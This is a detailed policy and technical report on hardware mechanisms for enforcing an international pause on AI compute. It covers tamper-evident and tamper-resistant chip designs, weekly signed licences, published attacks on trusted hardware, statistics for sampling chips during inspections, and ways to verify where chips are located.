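A tamper-evident chip shows visible traces of interference, which deters attackers who fear discovery, provided that inspectors can examine the chip. CNAS suggests starting with firmware, then making chips tamper-evident and finally tamper-proof, so that inspections matter less. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for an international agreement, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites.

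How well that analogy fits a soft pause depends on what happens after a breach. If a government openly removed the gate from its chips during a one-year pause, other states would learn nothing new from the broken seals, and the chips would keep running until those states found a way to stop them. Tamper evidence would work better against a company trying to keep a few thousand chips running in secret, because one surprise inspection could expose the company.

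### A processor that screens instructions

The published design closest to Buterin's is flexHEG. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, which also proposes a protected clock, describes a separate compliance processor that instructions have to pass through before the AI chip can load them. This processor can apply any rule written as a program, such as a cap on the size of a training run or a requirement for an unexpired licence. Several parties jointly sign the rules and renew them by broadcasting updates. If the only rule were that the chip needs three valid signatures for the current week, it would be a gated chip of the kind Buterin describes.

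Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) turned the memo into an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, in the same month. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, then commissioned a three-part study. Its overview is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say that the technology's most distinctive advantages would be in international governance. A rule that rival states approve together is harder to implement in a chipmaker's own firmware, because the states would have to take that firmware on trust.

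In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne call the compliance processor a guarantee processor and want its design to be public, so that outsiders can check it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The AI chip itself is far too complicated, and its design too secret, for this kind of inspection. A device could also carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow whichever two agree, so that a hidden flaw in one would not decide the outcome.

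In the arrangement Petrie and Aarne prefer, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip, so it can control the chip without anyone having to trust the chip's internal workings. The processor also encrypts what leaves the device, so that only approved devices can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power this would take on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip. Encrypting a byte takes about 75 simple operations. The H100 exchanges up to 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips, so encrypting that traffic would take 67.5 trillion operations a second, about 3% of the 1,980 trillion it can perform. Encrypting all traffic with its memory would take about 11%, and encrypting only the slower connection to the rest of the computer about 0.5%.

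Ansari says that the published literature has not yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through another processor. The encryption figures answer part of this objection, but they are counts of operations and give little information about delay, which matters when thousands of chips wait for one another's results. A gate that only checks a weekly signature would not need encryption, but it would have to be placed where the owner could not bypass it, and the traffic would still have to pass through it.

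Petrie and Aarne suggest that the quickest way to build such a gate may be to replace the network card, which connects each server to the others. Amazon already uses custom network cards as a security boundary in its cloud. For a soft pause, this gate would probably be weaker than one inside the chip. Chips in the same server or rack often have direct links that bypass the network card, so a missed renewal would break up large clusters but could leave smaller groups of chips working together.

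A tamper-responsive enclosure would protect the processor. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the device would destroy the chip by applying a surge of voltage, permanently changing thousands of tiny fuses, or igniting a thin layer of reactive material. The memo adds that loss of power could also trigger the destruction, so that an attacker could not prevent it by draining the battery first.

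A design that ruins the chip when its enclosure's battery runs down would be awkward in a pause meant to last only one or two years. Many owners would switch off idle machines to save electricity, and the batteries could run down before the pause ended. Owners would have to keep every enclosure powered throughout, or the designers would have to settle for a less drastic response to a dead battery.

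A more basic difference from Buterin's scheme is that flexHEG is meant to let people change the rules without changing the hardware. An authorized update may also change who has to approve later updates. The signers could therefore approve a rule that exempts certain serial numbers. If every update needed all three signatures, any one signer could block this, but under a 2-of-3 rule two signers could do it over the third's objection. Fixing the renewal rule permanently would remove this danger, but also most of the design's flexibility.

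The memo expressed hope of showing convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power use in detail from outside. This can help to detect what the chip is doing, but it does not test whether a licence can stop it. Two months after their report, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described flexHEG modules as conceptual and recommended pursuing offline licensing in parallel. In April 2026 Ansari classed flexHEG among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

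### Thousands of small gates

In his 2025 paper, Petrie proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks for a licence independently. In a design with a single security module or guarantee processor, an attacker has only one component to defeat.

Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as sending a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block verifies a licence, and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part, so packets fail to arrive and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them.

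Petrie relies on a published circuit that checks ECDSA signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, and a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Each block's public key is part of the circuit pattern, so the chip contains no secret key for an attacker to extract.

Petrie acknowledges that placing thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a fault in one block could stop a legitimate user from using the chip. If a chip needed all 10,000 of its blocks to work and each had a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent fault, about 1% of chips would fail. He expects the usual methods for making chip components reliable to deal with such faults.

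He is mainly concerned with attacks by a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. His paper treats resisting a government that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious aim, though that case matters most for an international pause.

#### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, so that one flaw could not unlock the chip. The main kind generates a random nonce and requires a signature on it. Because random number generators are hard to verify, other blocks could use a fixed block number combined with a counter in permanent memory instead of a nonce.

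Some blocks could use AES, a standard encryption method, instead of public-key cryptography, which a future quantum computer might break. Each of these blocks would share a secret 256-bit key with the authority that issues licences. An attacker might read the key out of the chip, so each block should have a different key.

The last kind uses no cryptography. The maker stores 10,000 random bits in a block and gives a copy to the authority. Each month the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence has to contain the bits at those positions. Over five years, Petrie allows for about 100 licences, which reveal at most 5,000 of the bits. An owner who kept every licence would know about half of the 50 bits needed for a new one and would have to guess the other 25, which could take up to 2^25, or 34 million, guesses. If the block waits a second between guesses, trying them all takes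 about a year.

This estimate looks too generous if the owner can keep requesting new positions, for instance by restarting the chip. About one request in 84,000 would cover at least 40 bits that the owner already knew. At one request a second, this would happen about once a day, and the remaining bits, ten at most, would take up to 1,024 guesses, or 17 minutes. Storing more secret bits would solve the problem but make each block larger.

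Ansari compares the blocks with an enclosed guarantee processor. The blocks provide redundancy but are spread across the chip's surface with no single protective boundary. The processor is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure. Ansari favours it for international verification. For domestic rules that cloud companies accept willingly, Ansari would adapt the performance counters that chips already have, which are cheaper but easier to manipulate.

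All of these designs also depend on the factory building the chip as designed, and imaging a sample of finished chips only partly checks this. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods for detecting tampering during design and manufacture, finds that none gives enough protection alone, and recommends combining several.

### From one licence per chip to one for all

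Petrie's 2024 paper lists the use of one licence on thousands of chips as an attack, and each licence contains an identity number to prevent it. Buterin wants one licence to work on many chips, so the designs need changes before they could serve his scheme.

| Design | What ties a licence to one chip | Change needed for a device-independent signature |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The chip's identity number | Remove it, and use the week as the licence number |
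| CNAS security module | A chip-specific licence | Use one weekly licence, and let the signers control required updates |
| flexHEG | Nothing, unless the rules name particular chips | Fix the renewal rule, or require every signer to approve changes |
| Security blocks | A random nonce from each block | Replace the nonces with a shared week number |

The change to firmware licensing is small. The firmware can store the weekly allowance, so the licence needs only the week number and the signatures. The firmware's other checks can stay the same, though the three signers would still have to approve new firmware.

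The security blocks need a larger change, because the random nonce that makes each licence fresh also ties it to one block. Petrie's alternative, which uses a counter, is a better starting point. If the block number is removed and the count follows the calendar, every block on every chip expects the same number in the same week. The drawback is that chips that have sat unused could run on old licences, which a nonce would prevent.

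Using a shared week number instead of nonces would greatly reduce the data transferred for each licence. With 10,000 blocks and 16-byte nonces, a chip has to send 160 kilobytes and receive about 640 kilobytes of signatures per licence. (Petrie's figure of 10 kilobytes corresponds to fewer than a thousand blocks.) With a shared week number, the chip sends nothing, and every block uses the same three ECDSA signatures, which total 192 bytes. The circuit in each block can check them one after another.

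Each block would also need its own permanent counter. Five years of weekly licences would take 2.6 million fuses across the chip, or about 18 million if each weekly allowance were split into daily parts. One shared counter would take less space but give attackers a single target.

The blocks based on secrets do not suit Buterin's scheme. If every chip held the same secret, an attacker who extracted it from one chip could unlock all of them, and if the secrets differed, each chip would again need its own licence. Designers could still protect against a broken signature method by using a different public-key algorithm in some blocks, ideally one that resists quantum computers.

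The chip designs leave open some questions about putting several bodies in charge. Ansari rates multi-party approval of training runs as speculative, the lowest of four grades, and notes that no prototype exists. One open question is what should happen when a party does not respond. Under Buterin's rule, every gated chip stops.

### How long they would take to build

Firmware licensing is by far the fastest design to deploy. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six months, and that in the best case chipmakers could deploy it to new and existing chips within a year. He also suggested ways to get owners to install it, including requiring it by law, making future chip exports easier to approve, and making the update a condition of the warranty. Attestation could show which owners had complied.

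CNAS estimated that its module would take leading companies 18 months to four years of serious work. Ansari adds the four years that CNAS allowed for wide deployment, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range for flexHEG hardware built into the chip. They guess that chipmakers would need one to four years to change all leading designs. Using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development, which gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Their goal is large-scale deployment by 2027, but even if a manufacturer had started when their report appeared in April 2025, chips with built-in hardware would not have replaced the older ones before about the end of 2028. This helps to explain their interest in parts that a third party could add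 to existing machines.

A manufacturer that began in January 2027 would finish that process between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The timeline for a soft pause is slightly different, because old chips still count towards the world's compute even if they are useless for the most advanced work. If compute doubles every year and no old chips retire, as assumed earlier, and redesign takes one to four years, a 90% cut would become possible between 4 years 4 months and 7 years 4 months after work starts. A 99% cut would take between 7 years 8 months and 10 years 8 months.

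Petrie intends the security blocks for the next generation of AI chips but gives no schedule for them. They would face the same wait for new chips to replace old ones. Only firmware could impose licensing on most of the chips already in data centres within about a year, but its strength depends on the chips' existing security features. Petrie and Aarne describe one way to defeat such features. An attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, causing it to accept firmware the maker never approved.

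## Laboratory findings on tamper resistance

An owner gains very little by getting a single chip past its gate in this way. The gate fails only if somebody unlocks enough chips for a large AI project and keeps them running through the pause. Petrie and Aarne describe two training runs that give a sense of the number. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, to train its V3 model. More recent runs are larger, and O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example in 2025.

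If the world had ten million gated chips and one group unlocked 16,000 of them, the pause would stop only 0.16% fewer chips than planned. The danger is that the group could use all 16,000 on one project while nearly everyone else had stopped. A designer can therefore accept that some chips will be unlocked, as long as no one group can unlock tens of thousands, or preferably even a few thousand.

Whether a chip meets that aim depends on who is attacking it. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to break it, and tamper-resistant if breaking it costs too much for some attackers but not all. By these definitions, a chip that is tamper-proof against companies could be only tamper-resistant if governments might also attack it.

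### Who might attack the chips

The most common attacker would be the chip's ordinary owner, such as a company that wants to keep selling AI services during a pause. Ansari expects companies mostly to look for flaws in the firmware and the licence check, and thinks existing features such as secure boot can in principle stop these attacks. Companies also have to worry that an employee will report them, but this does not always prevent cheating. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let its cars cheat emissions tests.

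A well-funded group working in secret, perhaps in a country that does not enforce the rules, could also attack the chips physically. Ansari says that some of the equipment for this is commercially available but expects such a group to use it only on selected chips. A group with $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips could spend up to $100,000 on each, more than three times the $30,000 price of an H100 given in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

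A state has laboratories that can alter the circuits of an individual chip. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state using hundreds of specialists in a secret operation and thousands in an open one. Ansari thinks editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state, and sees a greater danger in a hidden bypass added during design, manufacture or packaging, because it would reach every chip in a production run. States that join a treaty might also help design the gate, and Petrie and Aarne warn that one of them could deliberately introduce a subtle weakness. A scheme with international signers faces this problem because the governments best able to defeat the gate would also want a say in its design.

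### How the defences work

Banks keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, which are small sealed computers that use a key without releasing it. The usual benchmark for them is FIPS 140-3, an American government standard. An accredited laboratory tests a device and gives it one of four levels. For physical protection, level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality parts. At level 2, opening the device must leave visible traces. At level 3, the device must also erase its keys when someone opens its cover. At level 4, it must detect a break-in from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature.

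Petrie and Aarne counted four devices from IBM and Private Machines that had the highest rating and were on sale in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers once broke an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders cannot easily judge how long a device would resist an attack by a government.

These modules protect secrets, but a gated chip has to stop computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest having the module erase a key that the AI chip needs to start. Petrie and Aarne see a weakness if the key only unlocks encrypted firmware, because a single employee of the chipmaker could leak the firmware and an attacker could then use it on every chip.

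Sealed enclosures extend the same protection to the whole chip. One kind has a fine wire mesh in its walls and measures the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if someone cuts through it. Another broadcasts radio waves inside the enclosure and checks how they reflect, though Petrie and Aarne note that researchers have tested one such prototype only with metal probes. Other sensors can react to lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature.

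Another type needs no battery. It derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in its own walls, so damaging the walls destroys the key. Reading the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks, so this type works best with active sensors.

AI chips are harder to enclose than the smart cards and small controllers that much of the research concerns, because they give off more heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. To cool an enclosed chip, Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop and passing its heat out through the enclosure wall.

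An enclosure that destroys its chip when opened would also prevent technicians from repairing the chip. Llama 3's training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones.

O'Gara and colleagues add that even a low rate of false alarms can disrupt a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a site with 100,000 chips would have 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the site would lose $30 million a year, or 1% of what its chips cost.

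Petrie's design spreads thousands of redundant security blocks across the chip, which avoids the need for an enclosure but leaves little space for protection in each block. Ansari compares the blocks with smart cards and payment terminals, and thinks Petrie's allowance of 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add defences against physical attack.

### Attacks on trusted hardware already in use

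Much of the public evidence on tamper resistance in commercial hardware comes from trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep a customer's code and data hidden even from the company running the machine. They can also produce signed attestation reports. Intel and AMD build them into server processors, and Nvidia offers a version called confidential computing on its AI chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warns that manufacturers do not typically design commercial chip mechanisms to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

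In 2025 researchers showed that a cheap physical attack could defeat these protections on Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reported that both makers called attacks requiring physical access out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to concern the same work, says the company plans no fix. The researchers thought dishonest cloud employees, data centre technicians or police might carry out such attacks.

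In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD server processors, again with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) again ruled out a fix because physical attacks were out of scope, and Intel also considered them out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that the attack could also yield keys that compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

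According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, this attack takes about 15 minutes. The post reports that the researchers forged an attestation report with nonsensical contents that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust, and that no update to the processor's built-in code can fix the weakness.

A physical attack could let someone run their own code on AMD's security processor, the component that protects the rest of the system. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also calls this attack out of scope, but it lists mitigations that the company released in December 2025.

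In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in AMD servers that could let a dishonest cloud company use firmware it controls to read protected data and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so the product should resist this attack.

Most of these attacks exposed secrets, which a gated chip does not need to check a licence because it uses only public keys. But an owner with stolen attestation keys could falsely claim that a chip runs the approved firmware. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, raise a similar concern about location checks, which also rely on keys inside the chip. The attack on AMD's security processor is closer to what a gate has to withstand, because a similar component might decide whether an AI chip may run.

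### Inspecting a site with 100,000 chips

If owners can forge remote reports, someone has to visit the chips, and tamper-evident seals make those visits more useful. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with constant video recording, as is done to monitor nuclear materials. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to do this unnoticed on a large fraction of a data centre's chips.

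Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, its owner has altered 1% of them, and an inspector examines 300 chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The size of the site hardly matters. If it had a million chips and 1% were altered, a sample of 300 would give about the same chance.

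The inspector also has to recognise the altered chip, which may be difficult if the owner has skilfully replaced the seal. The table shows how the result changes with inspection quality.

| Altered chips that the inspector recognises | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | about 300 |
| Half | 78% | about 600 |
| One in ten | 26% | about 3,000 |

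Repeated visits help if the inspector's mistakes are random, but they will never find a kind of alteration that the test cannot detect. False alarms are also a problem. If the test wrongly flags 1% of sound chips, a sample of 300 from an honest site will produce three false alarms on average, as many as the altered chips in an average sample from the dishonest site.

The 95% figure also assumes that the inspector chooses from a complete list and that the owner cannot swap chips before the examination. Petrie and Aarne expect that a cheating company might report altered chips as lost. If enclosures destroyed 1,000 chips a year through false alarms, the owner could blame false alarms for 1,000 missing chips, so inspectors would need to collect and count the destroyed chips.

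Spreading the altered chips over many sites would not help the owner much. If the owner split 2,000 altered chips, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, evenly among 20 sites of this size, each site would have 100. A perfect inspection of 300 chips at any one site would have only a 26% chance of finding an altered one. But if inspectors did this at all 20 sites, the chance of finding none would be about 0.25%.

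### Whether the owner eventually wins

One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had got hold of. Owners keep the chips for years, which gives attackers time to work on them while the tools improve. O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to study and alter chips are getting cheaper. A maker may be unable to correct a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

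The same expert and five other interviewees still said that putting security functions in a dedicated part of the chip would make it more secure. Petrie and Aarne argue that the system does not need to withstand every attack, as long as breaking it costs most attackers more than they gain.

The cost of unlocking chips has two parts, finding a method and applying it to each chip. Suppose a group spends $50 million on finding a method. If unlocking each chip then costs $2,000, the total for 16,000 chips is $82 million. At $50,000 a chip, the total is $850 million. If the process also ruins half of the chips, the group has to start with 32,000. It loses 16,000 of them, worth $480 million, as well as the money it spent working on them.

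Time also limits anyone who starts unlocking chips only when the pause begins. At one chip per workstation per day, a group would need 88 workstations to unlock 16,000 chips in six months. An owner who expected a pause could avoid this limit by altering chips in advance, while their licences were still valid. This is a strong reason to inspect sites before a pause as well as during one.

Physical attacks can also be quick. At 15 minutes per machine, one person could carry out the October 2025 attack on 2,000 servers in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Servers commonly hold eight AI chips each, so those machines could contain 16,000. The attack steals a processor's keys, which would not unlock a gate, but nobody has shown that unlocking one must take much longer. O'Gara and colleagues also cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics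 cards for use in AI data centres. The workers modified the cards, not the circuits inside the chips, so this is mainly a warning about gates on separate components such as network cards.

The argument from cost per chip applies only to attacks that must be repeated on every chip. Once an attacker has found a firmware flaw, stolen a signing key or hidden a bypass in the design, using it on a million chips costs little more than using it on ten. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that one flaw would affect only some of the chips. They also note that regularly replacing old chips forces attackers to start again.

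On this evidence, the cost of tampering with each chip could probably stop most companies and many secret groups if the gate were inside the chip and its firmware had no serious flaw. It might not stop a state that prepared in advance. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

### Tests that AI chips still need

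In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet extensively tested existing defences on the kind of chips used to train AI. They suggested starting with FPGAs, chips with circuits that can be reconfigured after manufacture, if chipmakers do not cooperate.

Later work has not filled the gap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires AI chips to protect models even under physical attack. This may encourage chipmakers to develop better defences, but the standard is meant to protect owners' models from outsiders, while a signature requirement has to withstand tampering by the owner. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes built-in monitors to detect corruption of a model's stored values, but it excludes invasive physical attacks.

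The most useful missing figure is the cost of unlocking each chip. A laboratory could try to unlock a hundred gated chips in a row and record the hours spent, the chips ruined and whether the work became faster with practice. Engineers would also have to run sealed AI chips at full power for a long time to measure false alarms and overheating. Inspectors could examine a mixture of altered and untouched chips, without knowing which were which, to measure how many alterations they recognise.

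These tests require a prototype, but people could start looking for weaknesses in existing chips now. In January 2024 CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of the AI chips then on sale.

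## What AI chips already in service can do

Chipmakers added these security features to keep out malware and to assure cloud customers that a machine is running the software it should. A heartbeat licence would use the same features to restrict the chip's owner. Some of them could do this almost unchanged, but current chips apparently have neither a routine that stops them when a licence lapses nor a clock that the owner cannot reset.

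### Feature by feature on Nvidia's chips

A chip that enforces a weekly licence needs signed firmware with rollback protection, protected memory to store the latest week it has accepted, a meter or clock, and a way to halt. It needs a device identity only for attestation, because the signature in Buterin's proposal works on any chip.

Nvidia's three most recent generations of data-centre chips are Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a security component called the CEC that checks the firmware before letting the processor start. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation, which lets Nvidia cancel a signing key. Petrie infers that the H100 also has protected memory, because rollback protection has to store the minimum firmware version where the owner cannot change it. He could not establish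 how much of that memory is free.

The H100 already will not start if its firmware lacks a valid Nvidia signature. But once the firmware passes this check, the chip runs until somebody switches it off, and the same firmware will pass again at the next start. A heartbeat licence would have to make the chip keep checking for a valid licence while it works, and stop in the middle of a job if the licence lapsed.

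Nvidia's chips are furthest along in proving their identity and what firmware they run. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a researcher, Grunewald, as saying that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, and it reports a successful demonstration with H100s. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia offers a fuller check through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. Each chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key that only it holds. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Owners can run this check daily or on demand.

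Fleet Intelligence also monitors Hopper chips but does not offer attestation for them. The service, not the chips, seems to be the limit, since H100s can prove their identity by other means. A retrofit would still require setting up a separate way to check Hopper chips.

The H100 also has many meters. Ansari lists counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. Engineers built them for debugging, and owners could easily manipulate them because software can reach them through the firmware. A weekly gate could count clock cycles instead, but that count stops when the power goes off, so it cannot replace a protected clock.

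Nvidia wrote in December 2025 that its processors contain no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking. A heartbeat licence needs a routine that stops the chip when the licence lapses, though not a remote switch. Nvidia would have to write that routine.

| What the gate needs | Hopper | Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Yes, on the H100 | Very likely, since the chips sign measurements of it |
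| Rollback protection | Yes, on the H100 | Likely, as on the H100 |
| Protected memory | Implied, with unknown spare space | Likely, with unknown spare space |
| Device identity | Yes | Yes |
| Attestation | Yes for identity, but not through Fleet Intelligence | Yes, through Fleet Intelligence |
| Meter | Clock cycles and debugging counters | Probably the same |
| Protected calendar clock | None known | None known |
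| Halt when a licence lapses | No | No |

The entries marked "likely" are based on the assumption that Nvidia kept existing protections in its newer chips. That is a safe guess for secure boot, but less safe for the spare protected memory, which Nvidia could have used up or enlarged in a new design.

### Chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei

Petrie calls the public documentation of AI chip security "quite limited" and describes the features of only one chip, the H100. Anyone planning a worldwide scheme would need the same information from every large chipmaker.

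AMD, like Nvidia, sells chips to other companies. Its Instinct data-centre processors have a built-in security processor that checks AMD's signature on firmware as it loads, as the company's open-source Linux driver shows. Beyond signed firmware, AMD would have to confirm for each model whether an owner can go back to an older version and whether the chip has spare protected memory. Outsiders have run their own code on the security processor in AMD's server processors, which is a reason to test the similar component in its AI chips.

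Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them mostly in its own data centres. Its servers contain a security chip named Titan that checks firmware at start-up and gives each machine a cryptographic identity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks where its TPUs are to protect against theft. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips in servers built around Nitro, a set of separate cards and chips that control networking and storage and check the server's firmware.

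These protections keep out customers and thieves, but in a soft pause Google and Amazon would each be both the maker that signs the firmware and the owner that wants to keep computing. Secure boot cannot stop an owner who has the signing key, so the three international signers would need some control over the firmware itself, or the gate would have to be part of the circuit. Nvidia's chips are a better starting point for a gate, because a data centre that buys an H100 cannot sign firmware for it.

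Requiring signatures on Huawei's Ascend chips would be difficult both technically and politically. Huawei researchers have published a design for confidential computing on Ascend that includes attestation, so the company has worked on several of the parts needed. For chips already in service, Huawei would have to confirm that they have rollback protection and protected memory, then write and sign the update. It is unlikely to do that against the Chinese government's wishes, and the United States cannot use its export rules to control chips that Huawei sells inside China.

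### Vendors have limited chips through firmware before

Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining is an example of a restriction that owners could earn money by removing. In February of that year the company released the RTX 3060, a graphics card that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another, which Nvidia said would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

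Within a month Nvidia itself published a test version of the driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. From May it shipped a version of the card that required a newer driver, which did not affect cards already sold. Programmers then wrote mining software that recovered part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that it said restored all of it. The limit had lasted about 15 months and only partly worked for much of that time.

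Some of that weakness would not carry over to a gated chip, which does not have to recognise one kind of calculation among many. The leaked driver is the more worrying precedent, because Nvidia itself had signed and released code without the restriction, so nobody had to get around its signature. A similar mistake in gated firmware could unlock every chip that accepted that version, which strengthens the case for requiring the three signers to approve firmware as well.

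Paid features on server processors have met far less resistance. Intel introduced On Demand on Xeon processors in 2023. A customer who pays for a function receives a signed licence for one particular processor, which verifies the licence, stores it in protected memory and switches on the function. The processor can also produce a signed record of how much the customer uses the paid functions. IBM has long sold mainframes with processors that stay idle until the customer pays to use them, including for limited periods.

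Intel's system combines signed licences, protected storage and a signed usage record in a commercial server chip. But few people gain much by breaking it, so its survival does not show how well the same parts would resist attack if a licence decided whether a $30,000 chip ran at all.

### Finding out where a chip is

Location reporting is the part of this technology that has come closest to becoming compulsory, because smugglers have repeatedly evaded US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

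AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through a data centre's walls. The favoured way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a message. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

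If a landmark server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Malaysia and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away, because light travels 1,500 km in that time and the signal must go both ways. The Chinese mainland is about 2,000 km from Singapore at its closest, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Real networks are slower than this, so the chip is normally much closer than the limit. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it look closer only if a machine nearer the server holds the chip's key.

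The method needs no new hardware. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, says it requires only a software update and is accurate to about 50 miles. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of a proposed US law on chip location new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports his account and adds that he acknowledged they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm it.

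#### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, could already do part of the job. It is a free, optional service for companies that run Nvidia's data-centre chips. The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends readings on temperature, power, faults and configuration to Nvidia's cloud. The owner can see all its chips on one screen, grouped by site. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether that would help against smuggling.

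Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program only reads information from the server. According to Nvidia, it does not change the server's configuration, and Nvidia publishes the source code so that owners can check this. The program therefore cannot slow or stop a chip, whatever it finds.

#### The CSET study

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen that compared five ways to check where chips are: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes delay measurement. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise says they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurement met all four requirements.

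Inventory software fell short on security, and much of what Fleet Intelligence does is keep an inventory. An owner who controls the server can shut down or deceive a program running on it. The signed attestation is harder to fake than the program's other readings, but it is evidence only about the chip's firmware and identity. The chip's location has to be measured separately.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that qualified. In none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurement. The simulations depend on assumed costs and smuggling rates, but because the result held in every scenario, one wrong assumption is unlikely to change it. CSET recommends delay measurement supported by a small number of physical inspections, though Feldgoise says delay measurement still has serious limitations.

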